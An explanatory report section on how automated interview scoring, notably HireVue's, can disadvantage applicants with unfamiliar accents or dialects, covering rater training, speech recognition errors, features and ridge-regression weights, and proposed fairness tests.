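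An experiment can separate these influences better. Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022) recruited 926 people in the United States and 1,133 in India for a study reported in *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*, a Brookings Institution working paper. The participants in India worked in human resources or had experience of it. Participants were randomly assigned to text, audio or video. Each judged three interviews, drawn at random from a set of 100 with Indian applicants, and said how likely they would be to hire each applicant.

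Participants who watched the video gave about the same ratings on average as those who only heard the audio. Comparing the audio and text ratings would be more informative about accent, but the researchers had not yet analysed the text ratings.

They did find that ratings depended on who was judging. In both countries, higher ratings came from people who trusted their feelings when making decisions and from people who held out for the best option instead of settling for a good enough one. Some traits mattered in only one country. Stronger support for women's rights, for example, went with lower ratings in India but made no significant difference in the United States. The participants gave an overall opinion instead of using an anchored scale. Most of the Indian participants also failed the survey's attention checks, although the researchers say this did not change the results. The experiment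 is therefore better evidence about casual raters than about people with HireVue's training.

### What training can remove

Structured rating works well against a rater's general tendency to score everyone high or low. Random assignment spreads lenient raters across applicants, averaging reduces their influence, and coaching can correct the worst cases. Two meta-analyses that Liff and colleagues cite found that frame-of-reference training improved raters' accuracy by .50 and .83 standard deviations. An anchored scale also gives raters something to look for besides a general impression, which may help them set an accent aside, as most of the British lawyers in the previous section did.

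Across five employers, Liff and colleagues found an average correlation of .24 between the automated scores and measures of job performance. This is modest, and it doesn't show that the grammar item contributed anything. But an employer who went back from structured ratings to interviewers' hunches would probably treat applicants with unfamiliar accents worse. A written guide is also easier to challenge than a hunch, because an outsider can point to the line that seems wrong.

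In research on rater training, "accuracy" usually means closeness to experts' ratings. If the experts also hear "we was" as poor communication, training will bring raters closer to the experts without making the ratings fairer to the applicant.

Vendors also remove some of the rater disagreement that might reveal a problem. Aspiring Minds, the assessment company that worked with Teodorescu and colleagues, dropped raters whose scores correlated below .5 with other raters' scores and differed from them by more than a point on a five-point scale. HireVue re-scored or removed answers on which its raters varied significantly. These are sensible ways to deal with careless raters and bad recordings, but if most raters mark a dialect down, a rater who doesn't will look unreliable. Some of the answers that divide raters may also be good answers in an unfamiliar style, and removing them leaves the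 model with fewer examples of how to score such answers.

Rater training is least likely to help where the guide itself contains the belief. The item "Uses Proper Grammar" comes close to stating a language ideology outright, and a conscientious rater is more likely to apply it than a careless one. HireVue could replace it with an item about whether a listener can tell what happened. It could also test how much the item matters by having raters score the same answers in standard and non-standard grammar, with and without that item in the guide. Liff and colleagues report no such test.

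## What speech recognition does to accent and dialect

HireVue's model scores transcripts produced by speech recognition software, so if the software transcribes an applicant incorrectly, the model scores words the applicant didn't say. The software can also tidy up what an applicant said, which hides some of the accent and dialect that a human interviewer might have held against them.

### How the software chooses words

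Speech recognition software looks for the words that are most probable given the sounds in the recording. Older systems divided the work. An acoustic model estimated how well the sounds fitted a possible sequence of words, and a language model estimated how likely anyone was to say that sequence in the first place. The system then combined the two estimates:

P(words | sounds) ∝ P(sounds | words) × P(words)

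The left side is the probability of the words given the sounds, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Newer systems combine these parts in a single model, which developers train on years' worth of recordings and transcripts. But these systems still predict the most probable words that match the sounds, as Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) explain in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system*.

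Speech recognition software can rewrite dialect as standard English because it weighs how well a phrase fits the sounds against how common the phrase is in its training data. Speakers of African American English can leave out "is" and "are", as in "he a pastor". Suppose the sounds fit "he a pastor" four times as well as "he's a pastor", but "he's a pastor" is twenty times as common in the training data. The software then rates the standard version five times as probable and adds an "is" that the speaker left out.

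Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, cite an estimate that African American English makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in open collections of training text. Common filters for text quality also remove it more often than mainstream American English. The effect is much the same as if the filters' designers had thought African American English was bad writing, even if they had no opinion about it.

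Unfamiliar pronunciation causes a different kind of error. In *Context-sensitive evaluation of automatic speech recognition*, Markl and Lai (2021) ran audio diaries from Edinburgh and the surrounding area through Google's software. It often transcribed Scottish speakers' "I've" as "of", and one speaker's "cat", with the final "t" made in the throat, as "car".

Guessing the likely word also prevents many errors. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) reports that adding a language model to a system without one cut the number of mistranscribed target words from 12,734 to 8,283. Removing the language model to protect dialect grammar would probably make the transcript worse overall.

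### Word error rate

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate. A person first writes down exactly what the speaker said, and the researcher compares the software's version with it:

word error rate = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) / words actually spoken

Suppose a speaker says "I be checking the orders before they go out" and the software writes "I've been checking the orders before they go out." The software has substituted two of the nine spoken words, "I've" for "I" and "been" for "be", with no deletions or insertions, so the word error rate is 2/9, or 22%.

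A transcript that dropped "the" and "out" would also have a 22% word error rate, but "I be checking orders before they go" still describes a routine. The first transcript looks more polished, but its mistake is worse because it changes the applicant's habit into something they have been doing lately.

The error rate also depends on what the researcher counts as an error. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a comparison of dictation systems, the rate for ElevenLabs fell by 3.5 percentage points when the researchers standardised both transcripts before comparing them. The drop was largest for systems that keep fillers such as "um" or write digits as words. A difference of a few points between two vendors may therefore have little to do with how well either system recognises speech.

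### Error rates since 2020

Much of the concern about speech recognition and race goes back to *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), which tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system did best, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's did worst, at 45% and 23%.

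The researchers then compared 206 short phrases that speakers in both groups had said word for word, such as "and my mother was a". The systems still made about twice as many errors for the Black speakers, so pronunciation and rhythm, rather than grammar, seem to explain most of the gap. All the white speakers came from California and all the Black speakers from the eastern United States, so some of the difference may have been regional. But errors also rose with the number of African American English features in a person's speech. The Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used few of these features, and their median error rate was 20%, not much above the 15% and 18% for the two groups of white speakers.

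Those five systems are now out of date. By late 2026, according to Harrington and colleagues, the best systems on a public leaderboard had an average error rate of about 4.4%. The top system got about 2% of words wrong when people read aloud and 5% to 12% when they spoke spontaneously, as they do in interviews.

Speech recognition has not improved equally for all accents. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people speaking English as a second language. In each set, they compared a standard American or southern English accent with the accent that had the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets.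 In one of those two, the system that did best with Vietnamese speakers still had a gap of 10 points.

These gaps are for the worst-served accent in each set, so they overstate what a typical second-language speaker would experience. The 16 systems also came from different developers, and some were built mainly to cover more languages or tasks. An employer buying the best product might therefore see steady progress where Metzger and colleagues found none. The results still show that a newer system can be worse for a particular accent, which a vendor would miss if it checked only the average before switching.

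For African American English, Mojarad and Tang tested five older, openly available systems on 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers. When speakers left out "is" or "are", the error rate rose across the whole utterance. Dropping the last consonant of a word like "test" mostly affected that word alone. Larger or better-trained versions of the same system made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

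Training a system on more recordings of the speech it gets wrong can greatly reduce its errors. *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on emergency calls in the Caribbean, cites research in which OpenAI's Whisper system had an error rate of 89% on Jamaican Patois. A smaller version of Whisper had an error rate of 30% after further training on Patois. But doubling the amount of Patois data would remove only about 17% of the remaining errors, according to the formula those researchers fitted to their results.

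Results for deaf speakers vary so much that an average would be almost meaningless. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026), deaf participants spoke to Amazon's Alexa in their natural voices. Alexa made no errors for half of them and understood nothing from two. For the rest, error rates ran from 0.61% to 30.91%. Speech to a home assistant is also easier to transcribe than a two-minute interview answer. According to *EvolveCaptions* (2025), developers train most commercial systems on fluent speech by people without disabilities, so a different rhythm or articulation can cause errors. A deaf applicant's automated interview has led to a legal complaint, which the section on discrimination law covers.

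### From transcript to interview score

In *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether transcription errors carry through to interview scores. They used two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people. They transcribed both sets in five ways, one by human and four by speech recognition, then trained and tested scoring models on the different transcripts.

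The commercial services showed significant bias in nearly all comparisons between second-language speakers and other speakers, people of colour and White interviewees, Black and White interviewees, and men and women. Some services were more biased than others.

Hickman and colleagues then tested the scores for bias in two ways. They checked whether the model's scores correlated equally well, in each group, with the observed scores it was meant to reproduce, and whether the model changed the gap between the groups' averages. For example, if second-language speakers were 0.10 standard deviations below other speakers in the observed scores but 0.30 below in the model's scores, the model would have added 0.20 of bias. The transcription errors produced no meaningful bias on either test.

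Both findings can hold because an interview answer usually contains more evidence than a model needs. Suppose the software transcribes the warehouse worker's coached answer about the forty mislabelled boxes, but writes "tables" for "labels" and omits "forty". The transcript still describes someone noticing a problem, checking an order sheet and delivering on time. A model that adds up many small clues could give it nearly the same score as an accurate transcript. Pentland, Fuller and colleagues (2022), in *Does Accuracy Matter?*, found something similar in other research on speech. Individual language features differed greatly between human and machine transcripts, but models classified the two kinds of transcript about equally well.

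Transcription errors also do less harm to a group's average score if they are unrelated to the quality of the answer. Omitting the word "forty" might slightly lower one applicant's score, and omitting a rambling aside might raise another's. Such errors make individual scores less reliable but don't push them all in one direction.

In another setting, though, transcription errors did affect the scores. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria*, studied software that gives maths tutors feedback on how they talk to students. It looks for useful "talk moves", such as asking a student to explain their reasoning. The software found talk moves in 25.5% of Black tutors' utterances and 22.2% of white tutors' when it used human transcripts. With Whisper's transcripts, it found them in 20.2% and 19.8%, so the Black tutors' lead almost vanished. Whisper's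 word error rate was 48% for Black tutors and 39% for white tutors.

One possible reason for the different result is that Ezema and colleagues trained their model on human transcripts and then tested it on machine ones. But when they trained it on both, switching from human to machine transcripts still reduced its accuracy for Black tutors by as much as before.

Length seems a better explanation. The tutors' utterances lasted about three and a half seconds on average, while HireVue's training answers averaged nearly two minutes. A couple of wrong words can ruin a three-second question. If this is right, transcription errors should most affect applicants who say little. According to the audit that Markl and McNulty cite, applicants from minority backgrounds were more likely to give very short answers. The tutoring study was small, however, with 13 Black and 13 white tutors in the part about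 scores. Small-group lessons are also probably harder to transcribe than one person speaking alone at a computer.

Hickman and colleagues' result is reassuring about group averages, but individual applicants can still get bad transcripts. In Koenecke and colleagues' data, 23% of the clips of Black speakers had at least half the words wrong, compared with 1.6% of the clips of white speakers. Current systems should do much better. But if 2% of a group still got useless transcripts and each scored one standard deviation lower as a result, the group's average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations. No one would call that difference meaningful, yet those applicants would probably lose their chance of the job.

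The study also used broad groups. "Second-language speakers" includes people with accents the software handles well and people with accents it handles badly. The study did not compare regional accents with each other, or deaf speakers with hearing speakers. The interviews were for practice, so nobody had a job at stake.

The observed scores also limit both tests, which will show no bias if the model copies the raters' prejudices equally well for everyone. Hickman and colleagues tested only whether transcription adds bias to those scores, and found that it essentially does not.

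### What a transcript hides

A scorer that works only from a transcript cannot mark anyone down directly for an accent or a creaky voice. (Some newer models take the audio itself, and a later section covers them.)

Speech recognition can also hide grammar. In Harrington and colleagues' study of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, a version of Whisper sometimes transcribed "they was" as "they were". If it similarly changed "We was two people short, so I done the labels myself" to "We were two people short, so I did the labels myself", a scorer checking for "proper grammar" would find nothing wrong. It would also be harder for a model to learn the raters' prejudice. A rater might have marked the answer down for "we was", but the model would have to predict that low rating from a transcript in standard English.

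Speech recognition sometimes changes dialect grammar into standard grammar, which helps some applicants. These corrections come from the same skew in the training data that causes transcription errors, and they are unreliable. The software turned one speaker's "I were like, just messing about" into "I don't like just messing about". It can correct a form that is close to the standard, but speech that is further away, like Jamaican Patois, may come out as nonsense. Applicants whose grammar differs only slightly from the standard would probably gain the most.

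The change can also remove information. Mojarad and Tang describe earlier research in which systems from Google and Mozilla made more errors on and around the "be" that marks a habit than on other uses of "be". They could transcribe "be comin'" as "became", for instance. An applicant might then avoid a penalty for bad grammar, but the transcript would lose part of what they meant.

Speech recognition can also remove fillers, though this varies by system. Google's software left out "uh" and "um" in Markl and Lai's recordings and sometimes deleted false starts and repetitions. It also made more errors near hesitations, so people who seemed to be reading from notes got better transcripts. Some current dictation systems have a setting that removes fillers. A vendor that chooses this setting is in effect deciding whether "um" should count against an applicant, even if its engineer only wants to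 make transcripts easier to read.

*Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (2026), a review of research on medical transcription, reports that commercial systems sometimes invented filler words, and that errors with such words were more common for Black speakers. A scorer that counted fillers could then penalise people for hesitations they never made.

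Errors in a transcript can still reveal a speaker's accent. The system in Harrington and colleagues' study transcribed "Leicester" as "less time" and "Gurmukhi", the script in which Sikhs write Punjabi, as "good monkey". If raters had given lower marks to speakers whose accents produced garbled transcripts, a model could learn to associate garbled text with low marks. Hickman and colleagues' results suggest that this has little effect on average, at least for the groups they compared.

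### Vendors' claims and safeguards

In an undated description of its products, HireVue claims that its transcription has "near-human accuracy on a variety of accents and dialects". The description gives no error rates and does not list the accents. HireVue uses Rev.ai to transcribe interviews that its AI scores and Google's service for recorded interviews that it doesn't score. The studies above show that a system can be close to human accuracy for many accents and still do badly with others, but none gives an error rate for HireVue's own interviews, so they can't show that its claim is false.

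Developers say they are fixing the problem. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Amazon and Google have projects to collect more varied speech, and that OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings. But Whisper came out in 2022, and Ezema and colleagues and Harrington and colleagues both found the errors they report in versions of it. Koenecke told Axios that more data alone won't be enough and that developers need to keep testing across dialects and accents. HireVue's chief science officer, Mike Hudy, replied that its assessments help ensure that employers judge candidates only on job-related skills, which did not address error rates.

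Ezema and colleagues trained Whisper further on roughly equal amounts of speech from Black and white tutors, and its error rate fell from 44% to 35% for Black tutors and from 32% to 28% for white tutors. The tutoring software's accuracy improved for Black tutors and stayed the same for white tutors. A vendor with thousands of recorded interviews could try something similar, although it would need consent and accurate human transcripts.

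Employers may also count on recruiters to catch transcription mistakes, but this is hard when the wrong words still make sense. In Harrington and colleagues' study, the software got about 10% of the transcript wrong. That is within the range they report for spontaneous speech in general, and they tested no speakers with a standard accent, so the figure is not evidence of bias. The kinds of error are more worrying than the rate. Just over a quarter of the substitutions made sense and sounded like the original but changed the meaning, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". The software replaced or dropped pronouns more often than any other kind of word. In an interview, a missing "I" could hide what the applicant was responsible for.

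A reviewer who reads a transcript while listening also tends to hear the words written there. In a pilot study that Harrington and colleagues describe, fewer than half the reviewers corrected wrong pronouns and place names, even though the audio was good. The researchers, who are trained in phonetics, still missed several errors in their own first rounds of checking.

Transcription errors may also lead a recruiter who watches a captioned interview to rate the applicant lower, even when no model scores the answer. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) reports that viewers gave lower ratings to speakers and their talks when the automatic subtitles contained errors, although an earlier study found no such effect. HireVue could reduce this risk by letting applicants read and correct their transcripts before anyone else sees them. It could also report error rates for different accents and dialects, and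 how much scores change when a person corrects the transcript.

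## Features and weights: how an answer becomes a score

Software must turn an answer into numbers, called features, before a model can score it. Interview scoring has used three main kinds. Hand-picked features are properties that somebody chose to measure, such as filler words, speech rate, pitch, sentence length or range of vocabulary. Word counts record which words the applicant used. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. A typical scoring model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get the score.

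### Hand-chosen measures

Naim, Tanveer and colleagues built one of the best-documented early models, described in *Automated Analysis and Prediction of Job Interview Performance* (2015). They recorded 69 Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) students, all native English speakers, in two mock interviews each. Nine online workers rated every video. The researchers chose these workers from a larger group because they agreed with MIT's career counsellors about five test videos, so the ratings probably reflect the counsellors' idea of a good interview.

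The researchers measured features such as the students' pitch, loudness, pauses, speech rate, fillers, vocabulary and smiles. They put all the features on the same scale, which makes the weights comparable. The table shows some of the largest weights in the model that predicted whether the workers would recommend hiring a student.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Words per second | +0.138 |
| Width of the voice's lowest resonance | −0.134 |
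| Filler words | −0.126 |
| Share of the speech without vocal-cord vibration | −0.116 |
| Smiling | +0.101 |
| Different words per second | +0.088 |
| Average length of pauses | −0.088 |
| Positive-emotion words | −0.077 |
| Highest pitch | +0.070 |
| Articles ("a", "an", "the") | +0.069 |

Fast speech with many different words raised the prediction, while fillers and pauses lowered it. Based on the weights, Naim and colleagues advised speaking more fluently, using fewer fillers and more unique words, smiling more, and saying "we" rather than "I". Saying "we" would not have helped the warehouse worker, whose interviewer was waiting for "I". The weight on speed depends on whose approval or performance the model learns to predict. A model trained on HireVue's slow-speaking technical support staff would have given speed a negative weight.

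Some features may also measure something their designers did not intend. Naim and colleagues treated speech without vocal-cord vibration as a sign of poor fluency, since it includes silences. But pitch-tracking software often fails to detect the vibration in a creaky voice and records it as absent. The model could then have deducted points for this creak, known as vocal fry, although nobody had listed it as a feature. Similarly, the positive weight on articles would lower the scores of people who leave them out, as native speakers of languages without articles, such as Russian or Mandarin, often do in English. The study can't show whether either effect would occur in practice, because the researchers did not look at creak and recorded no second-language speakers.

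The weights are also hard to interpret. Naim and colleagues write that students who used more positive words got better ratings, yet the weight on those words is negative. Both could be true, because a weight describes what a feature adds after all the others are accounted for. If students who used more positive words also smiled and talked fast, the weights on those features might already have raised their scores. So an applicant or auditor looking at a single weight could draw the wrong conclusion about who gains from it.

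The model's predictions correlated at about .70 with the workers' ratings. This may overstate the model's accuracy, because many students had one video in the training data and the other in the test data. The researchers gave the students no job description, and they acknowledge that the ratings may therefore depend more on non-verbal cues than a real hiring decision would.

Sentence length, one of Markl and McNulty's two examples, was not among the features. It is hard to measure in speech because speech has no punctuation. If someone links everything with "and then", their answer might count as one sentence of 80 words or ten short ones, depending on where the transcriber puts the full stops.

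Vendors later used many more measures than a person could check. Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal (2020), in *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations*, describe models that the assessment company Aspiring Minds built to score "social skills" such as confidence. The models used 17 facial movements, the position of the head, and 1,964 features of the voice. For one model, the company asked five experts which facial movements should matter for each skill and used only those. It didn't do this for the voice features because people can't interpret them. Choosing features by hand is supposed to let people object to bad ones, but by this point that safeguard was largely gone.

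### A German answer and an English score

A score that relies on the sound of a voice can go badly wrong. MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found* (2021) describes how the journalist Hilke Schellmann applied for an invented office job through two companies' software. One of them, Curious Thing, interviewed her by phone and gave her 8.5 out of 9 for English when she answered normally. When she answered every question by reading aloud the German Wikipedia entry on psychometrics, it gave her 6 out of 9 for English. She repeated the German interview and got 6 again.

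Schellmann read the same entry to MyInterview, which scored recorded video answers. The software rated her a 73% match for the job, above at least half of the other people the journalists had asked to apply. Its transcript turned the German into nonsensical English, beginning "So humidity is desk a beat-up." A psychologist working with MyInterview said the software had inferred her personality traits from her voice, not her words. Fred Oswald, a psychologist at Rice University, told the magazine that intonation is not a reliable or valid basis for hiring.

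Curious Thing did not explain its score. Its co-founder replied that nobody had tested the system in German before and that the result was valuable data. The score may have depended partly on fluency. Someone reading aloud speaks steadily and with few fillers, in German as much as in English. Among people who answer in English, fluency probably goes along with proficiency, so such a score could look accurate until someone gave the system an unusual answer.

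The test involved one applicant and two products, too few to estimate how often such scores are wrong. It does show that an answer with no relevant content can get a plausible score. An employer who saw only the 73% would have had no reason to doubt it.

### Dropping the face and the voice

HireVue is the clearest case of a vendor that gave up both facial and vocal features. In January 2021, it announced that it had removed visual analysis from all new assessments in early 2020 (HireVue, 2021). SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, dates the removal to March 2020. HireVue said that language analysis had improved so much that the visual part no longer added significant value. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, also said in Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) that the feature "wasn't worth the concern".

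If the visual features added little, removing them can't have changed the scores much. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told SHRM that what people say and what their faces do often "align closely". The words alone could therefore provide much the same information. That is a good reason to stop analysing faces, but it also means that applicants whom the old model scored unfairly might have done little better under the new one.

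HireVue took longer to drop voice analysis. In February 2021, Zuloaga said that pauses and tone were still small factors in the model and that the company was checking them for bias. That June, Fortune (2021) reported that the assessments still considered speech as well as word choice. In a summary dated March 2022, HireVue (2022) stated that its tools did not assess any visual or audio aspects of an interview, including tone of voice. Markl and McNulty's account of HireVue's voice analysis was published in February 2022, so it had either recently become outdated or soon would.

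Other vendors changed their scoring at different times, if at all. MyInterview was scoring voices in 2021. MIT Technology Review also mentions Retorio, a German company whose video scores changed when candidates wore glasses or used a different background.

HireVue has since returned to scoring audio, but only for an English test. According to its 2026 AI Readiness Guide, the test is part of its newer AI Interviewer product and scores fluency and pronunciation. It is separate from HireVue's scored interviews, which still use only the transcript. With a separate English score, it is at least clear what is being measured, and employers can leave the test out for jobs that don't need it.

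### Word counts and embeddings

A model that uses only the transcript needs to turn it into numbers. The simplest way is to count words, individually or by category. Naim and colleagues used 23 categories from a standard dictionary, including one for hesitations that contained "uh", "umm" and "well". Software that only matches words against such a list would count the "well" in "the team worked well" as a hesitation.

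Counting individual words avoids fixed categories. The method is called "bag of words" because it ignores word order. Liff and colleagues used a version that records only whether each word occurs in the answer (1) or not (0). They point out that such a method can't distinguish the "hard" in "hard surface" from the "hard" in "hard task". It also can't distinguish "the manager thanked the customer" from "the customer thanked the manager".

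A bag-of-words model ignores word order, so it can't penalise applicants for telling a story in an unexpected order. This helps applicants like the warehouse worker, who described the problem with the labels near the end of the answer. An answer that used exactly the same words but started with the problem would get the same score.

Embeddings take word order and context into account. HireVue used RoBERTa, a language model Facebook developed from Google's BERT. RoBERTa turns a text into 768 numbers, and texts that it treats as similar get similar numbers. Liff and colleagues compare "green" in sentences about a green initiative, a green car and green grass. The numbers for the car and the grass are closer to each other than to those for the initiative.

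Using embeddings instead of word counts could help applicants who don't use business vocabulary. A word-count model might reward "resolved the customer's issue" and miss "sorted it out for her", while an embedding may place the two phrases close together. HireVue similarly said in a 2025 statement that its system can recognise the meaning of an answer whatever vocabulary the applicant uses, and that this makes it harder to score well by mentioning the right keywords.

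But an embedding reflects style as well as meaning, and none of its 768 numbers has a label such as "grammar" or "confidence". An auditor who found a large weight on the word "um" would know what to ask about, but would learn almost nothing from a large weight on the 412th number.

### How the model learns its weights

Liff and colleagues built a separate scoring model for each of 15 competencies, and every one used both the words and the 768 RoBERTa numbers. The score is a weighted sum:

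score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

Here x₁ to xₚ are the features of the answer, w₁ to wₚ are their weights, and b is a starting value. The model chooses the weights by ridge regression, which means finding the values that make this total as small as possible:

Σ (human rating − score)² + λ (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₚ²)

The first part adds up the squared errors over all the training answers, so it pushes the scores towards the human ratings. The second part penalizes large weights. If λ is zero, the penalty disappears and the method becomes ordinary regression. If λ is large, all the weights shrink towards zero.

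The penalty is necessary because the model has many features. Each competency had roughly 2,400 training answers, and a model with 768 embedding numbers plus one feature for every word could fit those answers very closely by memorising coincidences. If the only three applicants who mentioned a canoe happened to get high ratings, ordinary regression might raise the score of anyone who used the word. HireVue chose λ by training each model on nine tenths of the answers and testing it on the remaining tenth, ten times. It also added a penalty on score differences between demographic groups, explained two sections below.

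Ridge regression treats rare words cautiously, and this matters for dialect. Suppose the presence of one word were the only feature. Its weight would then be

w = d × n / (n + λ)

where n is the number of training answers that contain the word, and d is how far their average rating lies above or below the overall average. Take an invented λ of 40 and a word whose users scored 0.5 points below average. If 360 answers contained the word, its weight would be −0.5 × 360/400, or −0.45. If only 10 did, it would be −0.5 × 10/50, or −0.10. A dialect word that the model has rarely seen would therefore cost its speakers fairly little, even if the raters disliked it.

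An embedding could remove some of that protection. "We was", "I done" and "I be checking" may each be rare in the training data, but if RoBERTa represents all three as similar in style, the model can learn one penalty for the whole group. Liff and colleagues do not report whether this happens.

Ridge regression also keeps every feature and tends to spread an effect over several related ones. A preference for standard speech might consist of hundreds of tiny weights, none of which would look suspicious by itself. Liff and colleagues tried an alternative, lasso, which sets many weights to exactly zero and so produces a shorter list to inspect. They chose ridge because it predicted the ratings at least as well for every competency.

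### An example with two sentences

Suppose an employer asks applicants about their current duties. One says, "I be handling the complaints." Another says, "I usually handle the complaints." Both describe the same routine, the first in African American English and the second in standard English.

The weights in this example are invented. For brevity, one number replaces the 768 numbers of the embedding. It is −0.5 for the first sentence and +0.4 for the second, assuming the second is more like the answers raters preferred.

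| Feature | Invented weight | "I be handling the complaints" | "I usually handle the complaints" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| "complaints" | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| "be" | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0 |
| "handling" | +0.03 | +0.03 | 0 |
| "usually" | +0.06 | 0 | +0.06 |
| "handle" | +0.04 | 0 | +0.04 |
| Embedding | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.08 |
| **Score** | | **2.94** | **3.23** |

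"I" and "the" are left out because their weight is zero. The standard sentence scores 0.29 points higher, with 0.11 from the words and 0.18 from the embedding. The first applicant used "be" to express the same thing as "usually", but only the adverb raises the score. The weight on "usually" is therefore not harmless, even though an employer could want to hear about regular duties.

In a real answer of a few hundred words, the word features would probably matter less. HireVue's word features recorded only whether a word occurred, and most long answers already include "be" somewhere, as in "I wanted to be sure", so a second "be" would change nothing. Any difference would then come mostly from the embedding. Speech recognition might also have changed the sentence to "I've been handling the complaints" before the model received it.

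A score gap between one dialect sentence and its standard version would not be enough to show a bias against the dialect, because two standard sentences, such as "I generally deal with the complaints" and "I usually handle the complaints", might also get different scores. A fair test would use many pairs of answers and compare the average gap between dialect and standard versions with the average gap between two standard versions. If the dialect-standard gap were clearly larger, and mostly in one direction, the dialect would be the likely cause.

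### Communication and the other scores

The features for all 15 competencies came from the RoBERTa model that HireVue had tuned on ratings of Communication. The guide for those ratings listed "Uses Proper Grammar". Tuning changes the 768 numbers to emphasize the differences between answers that matter for those ratings. Liff and colleagues say the tuning taught RoBERTa how people use words in interviews.

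Communication had an average correlation of .74 with the other scores, higher than the averages for the rest, which ranged from .48 for team orientation to .61 for composure. Liff and colleagues' explanation is that clear answers reveal more evidence.

Another possible explanation is that a norm about speech spread from the Communication ratings into every other score. If raters preferred standard grammar, tuning would have made the difference between standard and non-standard answers more prominent in the embedding. Ridge regression would then have made that difference easy to use, because it shrinks weights least along the directions in which answers vary most. A problem-solving model could still ignore the difference if it were unrelated to the problem-solving ratings. But the raters judged communication and problem-solving at the same time, so the two sets of ratings may well have been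 related.

Part of the .74 probably arises because HireVue scored Communication on every answer and averaged the results, so the Communication score drew on the same words as each of the other scores. HireVue normally scored problem solving and composure on different answers from each other. Averaging also made the Communication score steadier. When applicants took a second interview, their two Communication scores correlated at .82, compared with .72 for the average competency. This steadiness alone would raise a correlation of .55 only to about .59, so it can't explain much of the gap. Nobody has worked out how much the shared answers explain.

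Researchers could test the two main explanations by comparing answers that contain the same facts. They could take 200 answers about solving a problem and have fluent speakers of African American English and of standard English produce matching versions. If clear answers score well only because they reveal more evidence, the problem-solving scores should barely change between versions. If a speech norm has spread into the scores, the standard English versions should score higher. The researchers could also remove the solution from some answers and keep the polished language. If a model still gave those answers high marks for problem solving, the marks would be coming from the polish.

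A further comparison could show where the penalty comes from. The researchers could have one group of raters judge Communication and a different group judge problem solving, and train models with and without the Communication tuning. The penalty came from the ratings if it disappears when the raters are separate, and from the language model if it disappears only when the tuning is removed.

Liff and colleagues suggest related studies in which each competency has its own tuned language model, the models share fewer features, and Communication has its own questions. These changes would probably lower the correlation and make the scores more distinct. But a lower correlation would not by itself show which explanation is right, because separating the models could remove shared evidence as well as shared prejudice. The matched answers would be a better test.

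### Current models

HireVue has since made one of these changes by tuning a separate language model to each competency. The company's account of its 2024 explainability statement mentions newly tuned competency models, and the 2025 statement lists 19. According to the AI Readiness Guide, HireVue used more than 1.5 million interview transcripts in the process. A preference that raters showed only when judging Communication should now have less influence on the problem-solving score. The 2025 statement does not report how strongly the new scores correlate with each other, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the change made.

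The Communication guide has changed too. The version in the 2025 statement drops the item on proper grammar and adds one called "Uses Appropriate Communication Style", which gives the lowest level to people who don't keep to "accepted communication styles" for the medium. The new item is less explicit about grammar, but raters still have to decide which styles are accepted, and they might exclude "we was". HireVue draws on rater studies from the past six years and does not say which version of the guide the raters used.

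To explain a score, HireVue removes a sentence or phrase from the answer and measures how much the score changes. It reports, for example, that "handle change very easily" and "deal with challenges" have large effects on the adaptability score. The company concludes that its models agree well with the rating guides. These results are useful evidence that the models respond to relevant content, but they can't separate the effect of content from the effect of style. If HireVue removed "I be handling the complaints", the answer would lose both the fact and the grammar. Replacing the phrase with "I usually handle the complaints" would keep the fact, so any change in the score would come from the wording.

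HireVue states in its 2026 guide that its scored interviews do not analyse or consider "speech patterns, accent, or dialect", because they use only text. This is true of accent, except that accent can cause transcription errors and may have influenced the raters. It is not true of dialect in the usual sense, which includes grammar and vocabulary. If the transcript contains "I be checking the orders", the model receives the dialect as part of the answer. HireVue may mean only that no feature is designed to detect dialect, which is a weaker claim.

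A text-only model can also pick up the length of an answer, the order in which it presents events, and any fillers that the speech recognition software leaves in. Liff and colleagues acknowledge that word use can reveal someone's age, gender, race and level of education. If an answer has too few recognisable words, HireVue's software leaves it unscored and sends it to a person. That should protect some applicants who give very short answers or whose speech the software can't transcribe, but not those whose answers are just long enough to be scored.

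HireVue can look for differences by gender, race and age because it collects or estimates that information. Zuloaga told Wired that it may be harder to know whether the system is biased by income or education, or whether a stutter could affect it. Dialect bias is also harder to detect unless somebody records which dialect each applicant speaks.

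## Large language models as interviewers and scorers

A general-purpose large language model can score an interview without any human ratings, whereas HireVue's scoring models were trained on tens of thousands. An employer or vendor gives the model the transcript and a prompt, such as "Rate this candidate's professionalism from 1 to 5", and it returns a number and usually a reason. This is much cheaper than hiring 30 raters, and it doesn't require anyone to define "professionalism".

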